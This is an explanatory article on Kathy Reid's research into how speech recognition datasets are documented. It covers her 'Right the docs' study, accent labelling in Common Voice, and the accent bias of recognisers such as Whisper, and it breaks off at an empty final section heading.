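# Kathy Reid on how speech datasets are documented

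## What is speech dataset documentation, and why does Kathy Reid study it?

Speech dataset documentation describes what a collection of voice recordings contains, where it came from and how people may use it. It may be a website, a README file, a catalogue entry or a file of metadata (structured facts about the recordings, such as each speaker's age). Engineers consult it when they choose recordings to train speech recognition software, which turns spoken audio into text. Kathy Reid, an Australian technologist and researcher, studies how well this information serves the people who depend on it. Her main paper on the subject, *Right the docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023), draws on interviews with 13 practitioners (people who create, buy, find or use speech data for machine learning) and an examination of the documents of nine speech datasets.

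### How a recogniser learns from recordings

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. During training, it guesses the transcript of a recording, and a program measures how far the guess is from the real transcript and slightly adjusts the recogniser's internal numbers to bring the next guess closer. Developers repeat this over many hours of speech. In 2017, a reasonably accurate recogniser took around 10,000 hours, Reid said in a 2026 interview with State Library Victoria. OpenAI trained the first version of its recogniser Whisper on about 680,000 hours.

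Older systems worked in stages. IBM's Shoebox, a 1960s machine with a 16-word vocabulary, first matched sounds to phonemes (the basic sound units of a language) and then assembled the phonemes into words. Since about 2016, most of the progress has come from systems that convert audio directly to written characters, as Reid explains in *Are you listening to me?*, an article from her department, the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU). A language model then picks the most likely words, usually by how often each occurs in the training data. This can cause errors. At a press conference in Canberra, live captioning software turned "Canberrans" into "Ken Behrens", the name of a wildlife photographer in Madagascar. In the school's *PhD Spotlight*, Reid explains that the photographer's name was more common in the training data than "Canberrans".

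As with words, a recogniser does best with the kinds of voices that appear often in its training data. LibriSpeech, one of the most common training datasets, came from a project in which volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. The books supplied ready-made transcripts, which made the recordings ideal for training. The speakers were fairly balanced between men and women, but most had an American accent, and Reid notes that the dataset contains much less African American English or Australian Aboriginal English.

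The usual measure of failure is the word error rate. It adds up the words that a recogniser substitutes (S), deletes (D) and inserts (I), and divides by the number of words the speaker said (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine speech recognisers in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. One of them, Wav2Vec2-large, which learned to transcribe from 960 hours of LibriSpeech, got 1.79% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's own test recordings and 32.15% wrong on Fair-Speech, a set of recordings that US speakers made on mobile devices. All the Fair-Speech speakers read the same sentences, so vocabulary cannot explain differences between groups. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine systems. The most accurate system on Fair-Speech got 8.45% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. In a separate test on accents, Indian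 and African accents were the hardest throughout.

Scarce training data is only part of the explanation, though. The largest Whisper model had a higher error rate on Indian-accented English than the smallest (19.0% against 17.6%) because it inserted words that nobody had said, and Ginjala and colleagues concluded that the design of the part that processes the audio matters most. They compared finished models without varying the training data, so they could not cleanly separate the effects of design and data. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also trace bias to design and deployment, but they point to training datasets that favour prestigious varieties of a language too.

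Most Indigenous people in Australia speak Australian Aboriginal English. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a variety with its own pronunciation ("aks" for "ask") and grammar ("never done nothing"), and with words from ancestral languages, such as *dardy* ("good" or "good-looking") from Nyungar. The variety has no nationally adopted spelling, so two careful transcribers may write the same recording differently.

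Rodriguez Louro (2025) reports on Indigenous-led interviews with its speakers in *'We gotta act white'*. One woman asked her device to call her sister, and it started calling a former boss. Others described putting on a "customer service voice" at home to get a device to work, and some took the failures as a sign of their own low intelligence. The interviews don't provide an error rate, but they reveal a burden that an error rate can hide, because a command that works only after the speaker changes her accent looks like a success.

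### Describing the data and describing the model

Dataset documentation describes recordings before anyone trains a model on them, while model documentation describes how a finished model performs on chosen tests. Reid and Williams keep the two apart because each helps an engineer catch a different problem. She can see from dataset documentation that a dataset has few older speakers, and recruit more before training starts. If she learns from model documentation that the recogniser makes more mistakes with older speakers, she may have to guess at the cause.

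Reid ran into this with Whisper. OpenAI had evaluated it by language but not by accent, so she tested it on English recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of speech from volunteers. Whisper did poorly on Scottish accents and many Asian accents. She suspected that its training data contained little speech with those accents. She told the ANU School of Cybernetics that she could not be sure because OpenAI was so guarded about where the data had come from.

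### Data statements, datasheets and data cards

Reid's work builds on three earlier forms of dataset documentation. One is the data statement, which Bender and Friedman (2018) designed for language datasets in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. They start from the sociolinguistic finding that pronunciation, grammar and word choice vary with who is speaking, to whom and in what setting. If engineers know whose language is in a dataset, they can reason about whom a system will serve. But in two surveys of conference papers that Bender and Friedman cite, 33% to 81% of papers did not even name the language under study, which always appeared to be English.

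In a data statement the creators of a dataset set out:

- why they chose these texts or recordings (the "curation rationale")
- the language variety, as a code and in prose
- the speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, how many speakers there are, and whether any have disordered speech
- similar facts about the annotators, who include the transcribers, and their training
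- the time and place, the intended audience, and whether the speech was scripted or spontaneous
- the genre and topic, and the quality of the recording
- the data statements of any older datasets that went into this one

The code comes from BCP-47, a standard in which en-AU means Australian English. The prose adds detail that the code is too coarse to capture. Reid says a colleague at a large company, which she does not name, asked her to find speech data in Spanish. When she asked which Spanish, the colleague gave her a blank look.

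A full description of a small group of speakers may identify them, so Bender and Friedman accept ranges in place of exact values. In *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which covers a later version of the form, Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major tell writers to say when they do not know something. Readers can then plan around the gap instead of having to guess what an omission means.

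The datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018; journal version 2021), is broader. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet asks a dataset's creators questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Creators explain who funded the dataset, which subpopulations it contains and in what proportions, what errors they know of, and what they paid the people who collected it. They also state whether the people in the data consented and whether they can withdraw that consent. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they want creators to read all of them before collecting any data. They oppose automating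 the task because they want creators to reflect on their choices while they can still change them.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) paid more attention to the reader. A data card is a structured summary of a dataset that emphasises facts nobody can infer from the data itself, such as upstream sources, collection and labelling methods, intended uses, and the reasons for decisions that affect how a model performs. Its readers include reviewers who may never open the dataset. Over 24 months, Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams at Google to produce 22 data cards, and developed a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. They also brought together 30 experts from inside the company, who had plenty of examples of poor documentation but could not name an exemplary one.

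### What the audio files leave out

Suppose a health service in Western Australia wants a speech recogniser for its phone line and finds Harbour Voices, a dataset invented for this example. It contains 100 hours of Australian English from 500 speakers, in 60,000 short audio files. A script can count the files and add up their length. An employee could listen to all of it in two and a half working weeks and form some impression of the accents. The service would learn much more from good documentation.

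| Question | From the audio files | From the document |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | Mostly young, Australian-sounding voices | 410 speakers are students at one university; 10 speakers, with two hours between them, say they speak Aboriginal English |
| Where did the words come from? | Tidy, complete sentences | Speakers read them from old novels |
| What are the speakers' first languages? | Guesses from accent | 350 speakers answered; 150 skipped an optional question |
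| How did the transcripts come about? | Nothing | The creators reused the printed sentence, even where a speaker changed a word |
| What did speakers agree to? | Nothing | Speech recognition, but no cloning of their voices |

Two hours in a hundred is very little, and the second row shows that the ten speakers of Aboriginal English were reading from a novel. The recordings therefore capture their pronunciation but none of their grammar. Specialists call such speech elicited, as opposed to spontaneous speech, which is in the speaker's own words. A caller who says "My niece, she did it" is using a construction that those two hours almost certainly lack. Knowing this, the service can commission spontaneous recordings, look for a second dataset or drop the plan.

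No single form is sure to fill every row. The 2018 data statement covers the speakers and the setting but has no entry for consent, which the datasheet covers. A form also doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, and Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is no proof of what a dataset contains. Someone could check by listening to the recordings, but one person would need more than 77 years of nonstop listening to get through Whisper's 680,000 hours.

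### How Reid came to the subject

Reid studied languages and information systems at Deakin University and worked in university IT for many years. She then became Director of Developer Relations at Mycroft AI, an open source voice assistant startup, according to STEM Women's *Kathy Reid*. The assistant often did not wake when she spoke to it. She attributes this to its training recordings, which came from men with deeper voices and a specific accent.

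After a master's degree at ANU, Reid began a doctorate there in 2020 on bias in voice data. One of her advisers, Jofish Kaye, had a leading role in Common Voice at the time, and through him she found part-time work on the project as a voice data specialist. She looked at whose voices the collection held, and told State Library Victoria that in most of its languages, younger people and people who identify as male had contributed most of the samples. She has also worked in the speech recognition team at the chip company NVIDIA.

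Reid and Williams thought researchers had devised the existing forms mainly for text, or for data in general. This is slightly oversimplified, since data statements have an entry for recording quality and the 22 data cards described audio datasets among others. But Pushkarna and colleagues left most questions specific to one kind of data out of their main template, so a speech team still had to work out its own. The augmented datasheet, a version of the datasheet for speech, came out only in 2023, after Reid had done her interviews. There was even less research on the people who use documentation. A group at Microsoft had studied practitioners in general and found their habits largely improvised, but hardly anyone had asked people who work with speech.

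Common Voice was one of the nine datasets in *Right the docs*, and Reid held a research partnership with the Mozilla Foundation while she assessed it. The paper's acknowledgements disclose the partnership, which brought no research funding. She and Williams still criticized the dataset because its datasheet on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, omitted large sections, including the curation rationale and the limitations. Reid defended her thesis in January 2026 (Reid, 2026). She now has closer ties to Mozilla as Head of AI and Machine Learning at Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets on terms that their creators accept. The platform now hosts all of the Common Voice data.

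## What did "Right the docs" find missing, and how do practitioners cope?

In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams found that nearly every dataset came with a summary, a purpose and the number of hours. Few included any information about the speakers beyond their gender, and none included a statement of biases or limitations. Practitioners fill these gaps by searching academic papers and listening to the recordings.

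### Thirteen interviews and nine datasets

Reid and Williams found participants through professional networks, open source speech projects and snowball sampling, in which one contact leads to the next. According to a March 2023 preprint of the paper, they approached 32 people, of whom 13 agreed and 19 declined. The ten men and three women lived in seven countries, with five people in the United States and three in Australia. Five were research scientists or academics. The others included engineers, a data annotator and two developer relations advocates, who help outside programmers use a product.

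The interviews followed the life cycle of a voice dataset and turned to bias as it came up. Participants could correct their transcripts or remove passages. Reid and Williams then coded the transcripts, attaching short labels to passages to compare similar remarks from different people. This produced 1,889 codes in 14 broad categories. The final paper uses two of these categories, practitioners' roles and the trade-offs they make. Reid and Williams stopped at 13 interviews because the themes were repeating. That is reasonable, but the 19 people who declined might have raised others.

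To find datasets, they searched the web for "voice dataset" and "speech dataset" and deliberately chose nine that differed in purpose, funding, licence and kind of speech. Five contain elicited (prompted) speech:

- Common Voice
- LibriSpeech
- African languages in the field, from volunteers whom researchers recorded on location
- the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, in which people say single digits
- LJSpeech, in which one volunteer reads non-fiction books, for training software that speaks

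The other four contain spontaneous speech:

- VoxCeleb, clips of celebrities from YouTube, for identifying who is speaking
- TED-LIUM, from TED talks
- HUB5, a set of telephone conversations in English
- CHiME-5, from people's homes, for software that separates overlapping voices

"Right the docs" covers nine hand-picked datasets, which show a range of practice but are too selective a sample to estimate how common any practice is across speech datasets. All nine are public. Reid and Williams doubt that companies document their private datasets very differently, because two earlier studies of industry teams found similar gaps, but those studies covered machine learning in general. Reid and Williams would also have included AusTalk, for its Australian speech, but it was offline.

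### What the documents contained

Reid and Williams wrote a rubric, a checklist of what a document might cover, based on the interviews and on earlier forms such as the datasheet. They checked each dataset's website or catalogue entry against it, along with the README file, metadata and academic paper where these existed. They marked each item "yes", "no", "implied" or "not applicable". "Implied" meant that a reader could work out the information. For example, the digit dataset has no entry for the length of its clips, but every clip is a single digit.

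| Item | Datasets, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Summary | 9 |
| Hours of speech | 9 |
| Intended use | 8 |
| Why the creators chose these recordings | 8 |
| Speakers' gender | 8 |
| Language, as a standard code | 5 |
| Persistent identifier | 3 |
| Speakers' accent | 2 |
| Speakers' age | 1 |
| Speakers' nationality | 1 |
| Recording environment, stated explicitly | 1 |
| How the creators transcribed spontaneous speech | 1 of the 3 where this applies |
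| Speakers' language heritage (such as their first language) | 0 |
| Statement of biases | 0 |
| Statement of limitations | 0 |

These counts describe the documents as they stood in 2023, when Common Voice was at version 13. An engineer could learn from the documents how much speech a dataset contained and what it was for. She could usually balance men and women in her training data, but not native and non-native speakers. None of the four spontaneous datasets came with a note on code-switching, where a speaker alternates between languages in one conversation.

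Some of the better scores are generous. Of the eight datasets that cover gender, two do so only in an academic paper, and LJSpeech is marked "implied". One participant, who needed a balanced dataset, said of the search, "Sometimes you really need to dig deeply into the corpus to find it."

### Errors in the tables

The paper includes no measure of agreement between coders, such as how often two people independently gave the same mark. A second reader might have caught several mistakes. The rubric has 41 elements according to the text, but the tables list 43 rows. Three spontaneous datasets have a "yes" in the row on where the prompts came from, which is meant for elicited speech.

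Reid and Williams also classify LibriSpeech as multilingual, but OpenSLR, the site that distributes it, describes it as about 1,000 hours of read English. Their 2023 companion study of accents, *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, lists Multilingual LibriSpeech as a separate dataset, so they may have confused the two.

The tables' entry for VoxCeleb has the most errors. It describes the dataset as monolingual, with no nationality data, no division into training and test sets, and clips that are all the same length. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017), in *VoxCeleb*, took each speaker's nationality from Wikipedia and listed clips of 4 to 145 seconds. Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018), in *VoxCeleb2*, described the second version as multilingual, with speakers of 145 nationalities, and gave the size of its development and test sets. Reid and Williams themselves list a country label for VoxCeleb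 in the accent study.

A likely cause of the nationality error is that they linked only the second version's metadata file. According to *SVEva Fair* (2021), a framework for testing speaker verification, the metadata covers sex and nationality in the first version but only sex in the second. OpenSLR's *VoxCeleb Data* page lists nationality labels for both. The two descriptions of the second version's file disagree, and a reader would have to open the file to find out which is right.

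With VoxCeleb corrected, two of the nine datasets cover nationality instead of one. The zeros for biases and limitations are defensible, but the documents contained more useful information than the tables suggest. Chung and colleagues wrote that the second version of VoxCeleb addressed "a lack of ethnic diversity" in the first, in which 64% of speakers were from the US. On the web page for *The LJ Speech Dataset*, Ito and Johnson (2017) warn that the recordings may contain flaws from MP3 compression. Neither remark is a proper statement of bias or limitations. Most of these corrections strengthen the complaint that the information is scattered and slightly weaken the complaint that it is missing.

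### Provenance and consent

The rubric has no row for consent, so the study can't show how many datasets document it. Reid and Williams mention consent only in a summary of how each dataset came about. They record it as "not provided" for VoxCeleb, "unknown" for TED-LIUM and "not stated" for LJSpeech. "Not provided" could mean that the speakers did not consent, or that the documentation doesn't cover consent.

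The VoxCeleb papers make the first reading more likely. Nagrani and colleagues started from a list of celebrities. Their software searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview", downloaded the top 50 videos, tracked the faces, checked that the lips moved in time with the sound, and used face recognition to confirm who was speaking. No step involved asking the speakers. VoxCeleb is the only one of the nine datasets that clearly has a privacy statement, but neither a privacy statement nor a copyright licence is a substitute for consent. Under the terms on the *VoxCeleb Dataset* page hosted by KAIST, a South Korean university, the original owners of the videos keep the copyright, and they may not be the people speaking.

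In the March 2023 preprint, Reid and Williams noted that LibriSpeech's speakers had agreed to record audiobooks but not to be in the dataset. A volunteer who reads a novel aloud for the public may not have thought about training a speech recogniser, even if the terms of the recording allow it. The final version omits their note without explanation, possibly to save space, since the same table also lost details about funding.

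Reid and Williams also get LJSpeech's provenance wrong. They call it a subset of LibriSpeech, which came out in 2015, but Ito and Johnson date the LJSpeech recordings to 2016–17. Both datasets draw on LibriVox, the volunteer audiobook project. Anyone using the paper's description to trace the speaker's consent would look in the wrong dataset. The LJSpeech page names the reader, Linda Johnson, and places no restrictions on use, but it doesn't record whether she agreed to have software trained to speak in her voice.

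### Chefs, Diners, Scavengers and Hoarders

Practitioners need different things from documentation depending on how they get their data. Reid and Williams describe four roles and name them after ways of getting food. The idea came from a participant who said, "us open source folks we're scavengers".

**Chefs** make a dataset to a specification, which might set the percentage of each accent or gender. They are the most likely to write documentation, so they have to decide what to record and in what form. One complained that "Everybody has their own JSON" (JSON is a text format for structured data). In the preprint by Reid and Williams, the same participant asks why the W3C, which sets standards for the web, has given no guidance. Another could not decide how finely to describe dialect. The options ranged from letting speakers label themselves to judging the pronunciation of every character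 in a sentence.

**Diners** buy data from companies, either custom-made or by subscription. They need to know whether a dataset suits their application before they pay for it. The nine documents reveal little about what Diners get, because Reid and Williams class only HUB5 as commercial.

**Scavengers** have the same need but no budget. The participant who supplied the name had looked at commercial datasets and found that they cost "tens of thousands of dollars". A Diner can presumably ask the seller questions, while a Scavenger often has only what the creators chose to publish. Reid and Williams find Scavengers "poorly served" because the documents contain so little about speakers and recording conditions, but later conclude that Scavengers and Diners "are well served" because every dataset has a summary and most have a stated purpose. A summary is enough to shortlist a dataset, but not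 to show whether an older speaker from Lagos will be able to use the finished product.

**Hoarders** keep voice data, usually a by-product of their business, in case it becomes useful. They can't predict which details about the data will matter, so they have reason to record as many as possible. This role has the weakest evidence. It is defined by a remark about what companies often do, not by someone's account of their own work. The advice to label data as fully as possible comes from a participant whom Reid and Williams elsewhere call a Chef. They do not say how many of the 13 participants fit each role, and one person can evidently fill more than one.

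The same participant admitted to putting little thought into the structure of one dataset. The team had copied that structure from a well-known speech recognition dataset. Reid and Williams point out that this kind of copying reinforces existing practice. If the popular dataset has no field for accent, datasets modelled on it probably won't have one either.

### Discovering an accent by listening

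Another participant had worked with a "very popular dataset" for a while and thought they knew it. When they listened to the recordings, they realised that all the voices were North American. They went back to the academic paper, where the creators had said plainly that they chose North American voices. Reid and Williams do not name the dataset.

An ordinary test would probably not have revealed this, because engineers often measure the word error rate on a held-back part of the same dataset. If every speaker in the dataset is North American, every speaker in the test is too, so a recogniser could score very well and then fail with callers from Glasgow.

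The story also exposes a weakness in the rubric. Reid and Williams gave credit for information that appeared only in an academic paper, such as the gender of TED-LIUM's speakers. By that rule, this dataset would probably get a "yes" for accent, although an experienced user missed the information. The counts therefore measure whether information exists, however hard it is to find. A sentence about accent on the download page would have saved the participant trouble. Reid and Williams also had trouble finding information, and their preprint describes "painstaking cross-checking between websites, papers and README files".

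Practitioners also listen to find out how the speech was transcribed. One participant said transcribers follow different conventions for sounds such as "um" and "uh". If a speaker says ten words and an "um", and the transcriber leaves out the "um", a recogniser that correctly transcribes everything is scored as inserting one word, an error rate of 10%. Of the three datasets with transcripts of spontaneous speech, only TED-LIUM came with a description of the transcription process.

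### Too much to store and too much to hear

Speech recognition needs a lot of data, and Reid and Williams found that the size of the datasets caused two recurring problems, one of which was storage. Common Voice took up nearly 80 gigabytes. A Chef described putting datasets on a university file server and building a website for them, but the IT staff shut it down. Each time a dataset moves, the old links to it break.

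A persistent identifier is a string that stays the same when the data's address changes, so a link in an old paper still leads to the data. It doesn't store the data, though, and someone has to keep the address up to date. Reid and Williams credit three of the nine datasets (HUB5, the digit dataset and CHiME-5) with a persistent identifier. But the one they link for CHiME-5 appears to belong to a conference paper about the dataset, which would leave two.

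The other problem is knowing what is in the data. One participant's team transcribed 12,000 recordings by hand, which came to only 20 hours of speech. Another asked how one person could listen to 100,000 hours, and said all you can do is "randomly sample and hope for the best". Exact information about the recording conditions would have helped, but only CHiME-5 came with an explicit description of them. Reid and Williams think this is because CHiME-5 is meant for separating voices, which depends on such details.

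How well sampling works depends on what the listener is trying to find. If a group of speakers accounts for a share p of the clips, and someone listens to n clips at random, the chance of missing the group entirely is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one clip in ten in the "very popular dataset" had come from outside North America, someone who listened to 50 clips would have had about a 0.5% chance of not noticing any of them. An hour of listening is therefore a good way to discover that everyone has the same accent. Small groups are much harder to find. If a group accounts for one clip in a thousand, someone who listens to 500 clips has a 61% chance of never hearing it, even though in a dataset of 100,000 hours that group could have recorded 100 hours of speech.

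## How should a dataset record a speaker's accent?

Only two of the nine datasets in *Right the docs* record the speakers' accents. In a companion study, *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, Reid and Williams looked at how speakers describe their accents in their own words. Most descriptions name a place, but some people mention their first language, how strong their accent is or what their voice sounds like. A preprint from February 2023 covers version 11 of the English recordings in Common Voice. The final paper, published later that year, uses version 13 and repeats the analysis for Swahili.

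### Countries, regions and blanks

Reid and Williams first checked how 12 open datasets describe accents. Five, including LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, have no accent data. VoxCeleb lists a country for each speaker, Common Voice lists a country or larger region, and a dataset from the British Isles uses labels such as "Midlands English". The other four record facts about the speakers' backgrounds. AusTalk, for example, records birthplace, native languages and other languages.

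They also contacted ten companies that sell speech data. Three replied, on condition that they not be quoted directly. Clients usually choose the labels, and most ask for a country or a region within one.

None of the 12 open datasets used a standard for accents, which makes them hard to combine. An engineer who wants more Scottish speech can't simply filter two datasets for the same label. *Vox-Profile* (2025) works around this by sorting the accents from 11 datasets into broader groups such as East Asia, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The groups are large enough to train software on, but they put Thai and Singaporean speakers together.

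### What en-AU hides

BCP-47 would give every speaker of Australian English the code en-AU. A newsreader from Adelaide would have the same code as a taxi driver who moved to Sydney and learned English at 30. If a recogniser works well for the newsreader and badly for the driver, the average for en-AU won't show the difference. Reid and Williams think this matters most for migrants and for places where accents vary a lot.

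Australians' own labels for their accents are more varied. The datasheet for Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice v24 English* (2026), a set of Australian recordings for a tutorial that Reid taught, lists six: "Australian English", "General Australian", "South Australia", "Educated Australian Accent", "Queenslandish" and "Sydney - middle eastern seaboard Australian". The last probably refers to the middle of the east coast, but a program that searches for "middle eastern" would misclassify it. The datasheet also gives the total length of the 55,673 recordings as 4.68 minutes, but at about five seconds each, they would last around 77 hours.

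Language codes only partly answer Reid's question "which Spanish?" The codes es-ES and es-MX would have helped her colleague distinguish the Spanish of Spain from that of Mexico. But Reid told State Library Victoria that Spanish also varies greatly between Barcelona and Valencia, and that people in Miami often mix it with English.

BCP-47 allows finer codes, which Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* proposes for variants of a language, such as Congolese Swahili and Chimwiini. Common Voice had treated these two as accents, although they have different vocabulary and grammar and their speakers would struggle to understand each other. The Swahili datasheet in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) now lists six coded variants, the smallest of which has one speaker in the dataset.

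### From 14,822 entries to 164 accents

Until mid-2022, contributors to Common Voice could only pick an accent from Mozilla's list. Mozilla then let them write as many descriptions of their accent as they liked. It explained on the form that where they had lived and what other languages they spoke could shape their accent.

Reid and Williams started with about 1.6 million recordings, kept one row per speaker and removed people who had not given an accent, which left 14,822 entries. According to the preprint, there were 861,134 unique speakers before the people without an accent entry were removed. That can't be right, because version 25, from March 2026, has only 99,724 speakers of English, according to Mozilla Common Voice. The 861,134 figure is probably a count of recordings by people who gave an accent, since it is 54% of 1.6 million and the equivalent share in version 25 is about 58%.

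Next, they merged entries that meant the same thing. There were around ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States" alone. They also split entries that contained more than one idea. "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" became three labels:

- Indian, which is a place
- Received Pronunciation (RP, a prestige accent of England), which is a named accent and also a sign of register, the style of speech that suits a social setting
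- tinge, which describes strength

They then linked every pair of labels from the same entry. An entry with n labels produces n(n − 1)/2 links, so this one produces three: Indian–RP, Indian–tinge and RP–tinge. The links have no direction, which loses part of the meaning. "RP with a tinge of an Indian accent" would produce the same labels and links, but the two speakers might sound very different.

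The result was 164 accents with 297 links between them. Sixteen of the accents came from Mozilla's list, and speakers had written the other 148. Reid and Williams used Google Translate for entries in other languages. One of these, which translates as "pronounced Ukrainian accent", is in Russian, although they identify the language as Ukrainian in the preprint.

### What speakers wrote

Reid and Williams assigned each accent to at least one category of descriptor:

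| Category | Descriptors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region within a country | 44 | Midwestern United States |
| Country | 42 | German |
| Region larger than a country | 15 | Eastern European |
| First or other language | 13 | non-native speaker |
| Register | 12 | academic |
| City | 10 | London |
| Strength | 10 | little bit |
| Voice quality | 7 | sultry |
| Named accent | 6 | Kiwi |
| Pronunciation | 5 | cot–caught merger (the two words sound the same) |
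| Mixed or variable | 4 | International English |

Three more categories have one descriptor each, including one for accents changed by surgery or disease. The total is 171 because seven accents fit two categories. "Kiwi", for example, is a popular name that also refers to a country.

Places account for 112 of the 171 descriptors, or 65%. The preprint gives 68% because it divides by the 164 accents. It also gives the share of the ten strength descriptors as 0.61%. This is a mistake for 6.10%, which the same table gives for the ten cities.

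The counts are of labels, many of which only a few speakers used. Seventeen speakers wrote "Midwestern United States" and eight wrote "non-native speaker". London had two speakers, and New York, Sydney and "sultry" had one each. By contrast, nearly 11,000 speakers in version 25 have the label "United States English". The taxonomy is therefore good evidence of the kinds of things people say about their accents, but not of how often they say them. It has since grown, and *Recording and transcript* (Reid, 2026), a lecture at State Library Victoria, puts the number of distinct accents at about 285.

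In the lecture, Reid also said that people often describe their accent as Eastern European instead of Russian, and she connected this with geopolitics. In the preprint, six speakers wrote "European", six "Slavic" and five "Eastern European". Few of them also named a country, and Reid and Williams speculated that current conflicts made some people reluctant to name one. They called the evidence weak, and it comes from at most 17 people. Some speakers may instead have thought that strangers couldn't tell a Polish accent from a Czech one.

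Reid and Williams suggest a BCP-47 code for English as spoken in Europe, modelled on es-419 for Latin American Spanish. The 419 is a United Nations region code, and Europe's is 150, so BCP-47 already allows en-150.

### How far to trust a speaker's own label

Volunteers check that each Common Voice recording matches its sentence, but nobody checks the accent. Reid and Williams also warn that Mozilla's list probably influenced what people wrote. The note on the form may also have influenced their answers, since it mentioned places and languages, the two most common kinds of descriptor.

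The preprint's restriction to English matters less now, because Reid and Williams conclude in the final paper that their categories are also useful for Kiswahili. But if Kiswahili speakers used the accent field to name variants with their own vocabulary, as Mozilla's example suggests, some of those labels describe more than pronunciation.

Another approach is to have an expert standardize the labels. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a linguist changed "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English" and "American accent" to "US English". If someone had written only "fluent", the linguist chose a local label based on where the person had lived and what languages they spoke. This makes groups easier to compare but loses regional detail such as "Fife". The paper stresses that the labels are "not definitive", because accents are partly a matter of identity.

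A dataset could avoid that loss by keeping the speaker's words next to the standard label. Reid and Williams also suggest that Common Voice ask separate, optional questions about region, first language and accent strength. This would fix a basic problem with free text: omissions are hard to interpret. Someone who writes only "Polish" may have a strong accent, a faint one or no opinion about how strong it is.

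### Accent labels can help to profile people

Detailed accent labels help engineers find out which speakers a speech recogniser works poorly for. But Reid and Williams acknowledge that the labels also make it easier to build an accent classifier, software that guesses a person's accent from their voice. Police could use a classifier to pick out suspects, and Reid and Williams say this was the main motive for a 2022 study of Turkish accents by Korkmaz and Boyacı.

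Reid gave the ANU School of Cybernetics a different example, in which a government department in Turkey used immigrants' accents to work out where they came from. If she meant the same study, the two accounts don't match. The study's title mentions Turkish accents and dialects but not immigrants.

Call centres are another worry because some already use software to infer callers' emotions. Reid imagines Services Australia, which handles welfare payments, detecting a caller's accent and making assumptions about their education. Reid and Williams also mention a kinder possibility, in which a service moves migrants up the queue.

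They reply on utilitarian grounds that better tests for bias outweigh the possible abuse. They add that Common Voice tells contributors what their recordings are for, and that people who choose their own labels have more control. This defence is fairly weak, because they don't try to estimate the benefit or the harm, and someone who volunteers to improve voice assistants has not agreed to help the police. Mozilla forbids users of the dataset to identify speakers, but does not forbid them to classify accents.

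Accent classifiers can be built without the new labels that speakers write themselves. *CommonAccent* (2023) describes English accent classifiers trained on version 7 of Common Voice, which came out before speakers could write their own descriptions. For now, the rarest new labels add little to the risk of people building such classifiers, because a classifier that learns an accent from one speaker may only learn to recognise that person's voice. But having so few speakers also makes those labels almost useless for testing bias, because a high error rate could be due to the accent, the person or a bad microphone.

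### Testing Whisper by accent

Reid used these labels when she tested Whisper, which did poorly on Scottish and many Asian accents. In the 2026 lecture, she said it "fails abysmally" on Malaysian, Singaporean and Thai accents. It did very well on Australian English and even better on New Zealand English.

Neither the lecture nor her earlier account of the test gives an error rate, the version of Whisper or the number of recordings, so it is impossible to tell how large the gaps are, or whether they are larger than chance differences between a few speakers. Some groups are small. Even version 25 has only 110 speakers labelled as speaking Singaporean English and 154 labelled as speaking Malaysian English. Thai isn't on Mozilla's list, so that group presumably depends on people who wrote it in. The 267 speakers of Scottish English made an average of 255 recordings each, compared with 52 for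 US English, so a few prolific speakers could have a large effect on the result.

A separate peer-reviewed study, *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, supports Reid's general conclusion. Whisper was more accurate with native accents than non-native ones, and with American accents than British or Australian ones. This makes her results plausible but does not confirm her ranking of particular accents.

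The labels can also help to fix the problem. In her January 2026 tutorial, *Make Whisper speak Australian with Mozilla Data Collective speech datasets*, Reid (2026) planned to show people how to fine-tune Whisper (train it further) on recordings from about 700 Australian speakers. They would then try the result with their own voices. According to the datasheet, the recordings contain Australian pronunciation but no Australian vocabulary, so fine-tuning on them might help Whisper recognise "vase" in an Australian accent but would give it no examples of words like "servo" (a petrol station).

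### Who is missing from Common Voice

All of this depends on people filling in their profiles, and most don't. Reid has tracked the gaps in a series of public notebooks, which are web pages that combine code and charts. The latest from Reid covers version 24. The English datasheet for version 25 has newer figures:

| Information | Share of recordings | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 64% | 23% |
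| Gender | 61% | 22% |
| Accent | about 58% | at most 23% |

The datasheet has no total for accent, so the last row comes from adding up its accent table, which may count some speakers twice. That table has rows only for Mozilla's 16 accents and "Other", so a reader can't see what speakers wrote for themselves. Version 26 is now out, but the announcement, Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*, has no demographic figures.

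People who fill in their profiles also tend to record more. Those who gave their age made an average of 72 recordings each, compared with 12 for the rest. A test for bias can include only people who gave the relevant details, so it provides little evidence about more casual contributors.

Among the recordings that list the speaker's gender, men made about 2.4 times as many as women. People in their sixties or older made only 5% of all recordings. Catalan is an exception, with many older speakers and a better balance of men and women. Reid attributes this to the long suppression of the language, which kept many younger people from learning it.

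## What would better documentation require, and what has been done since 2023?

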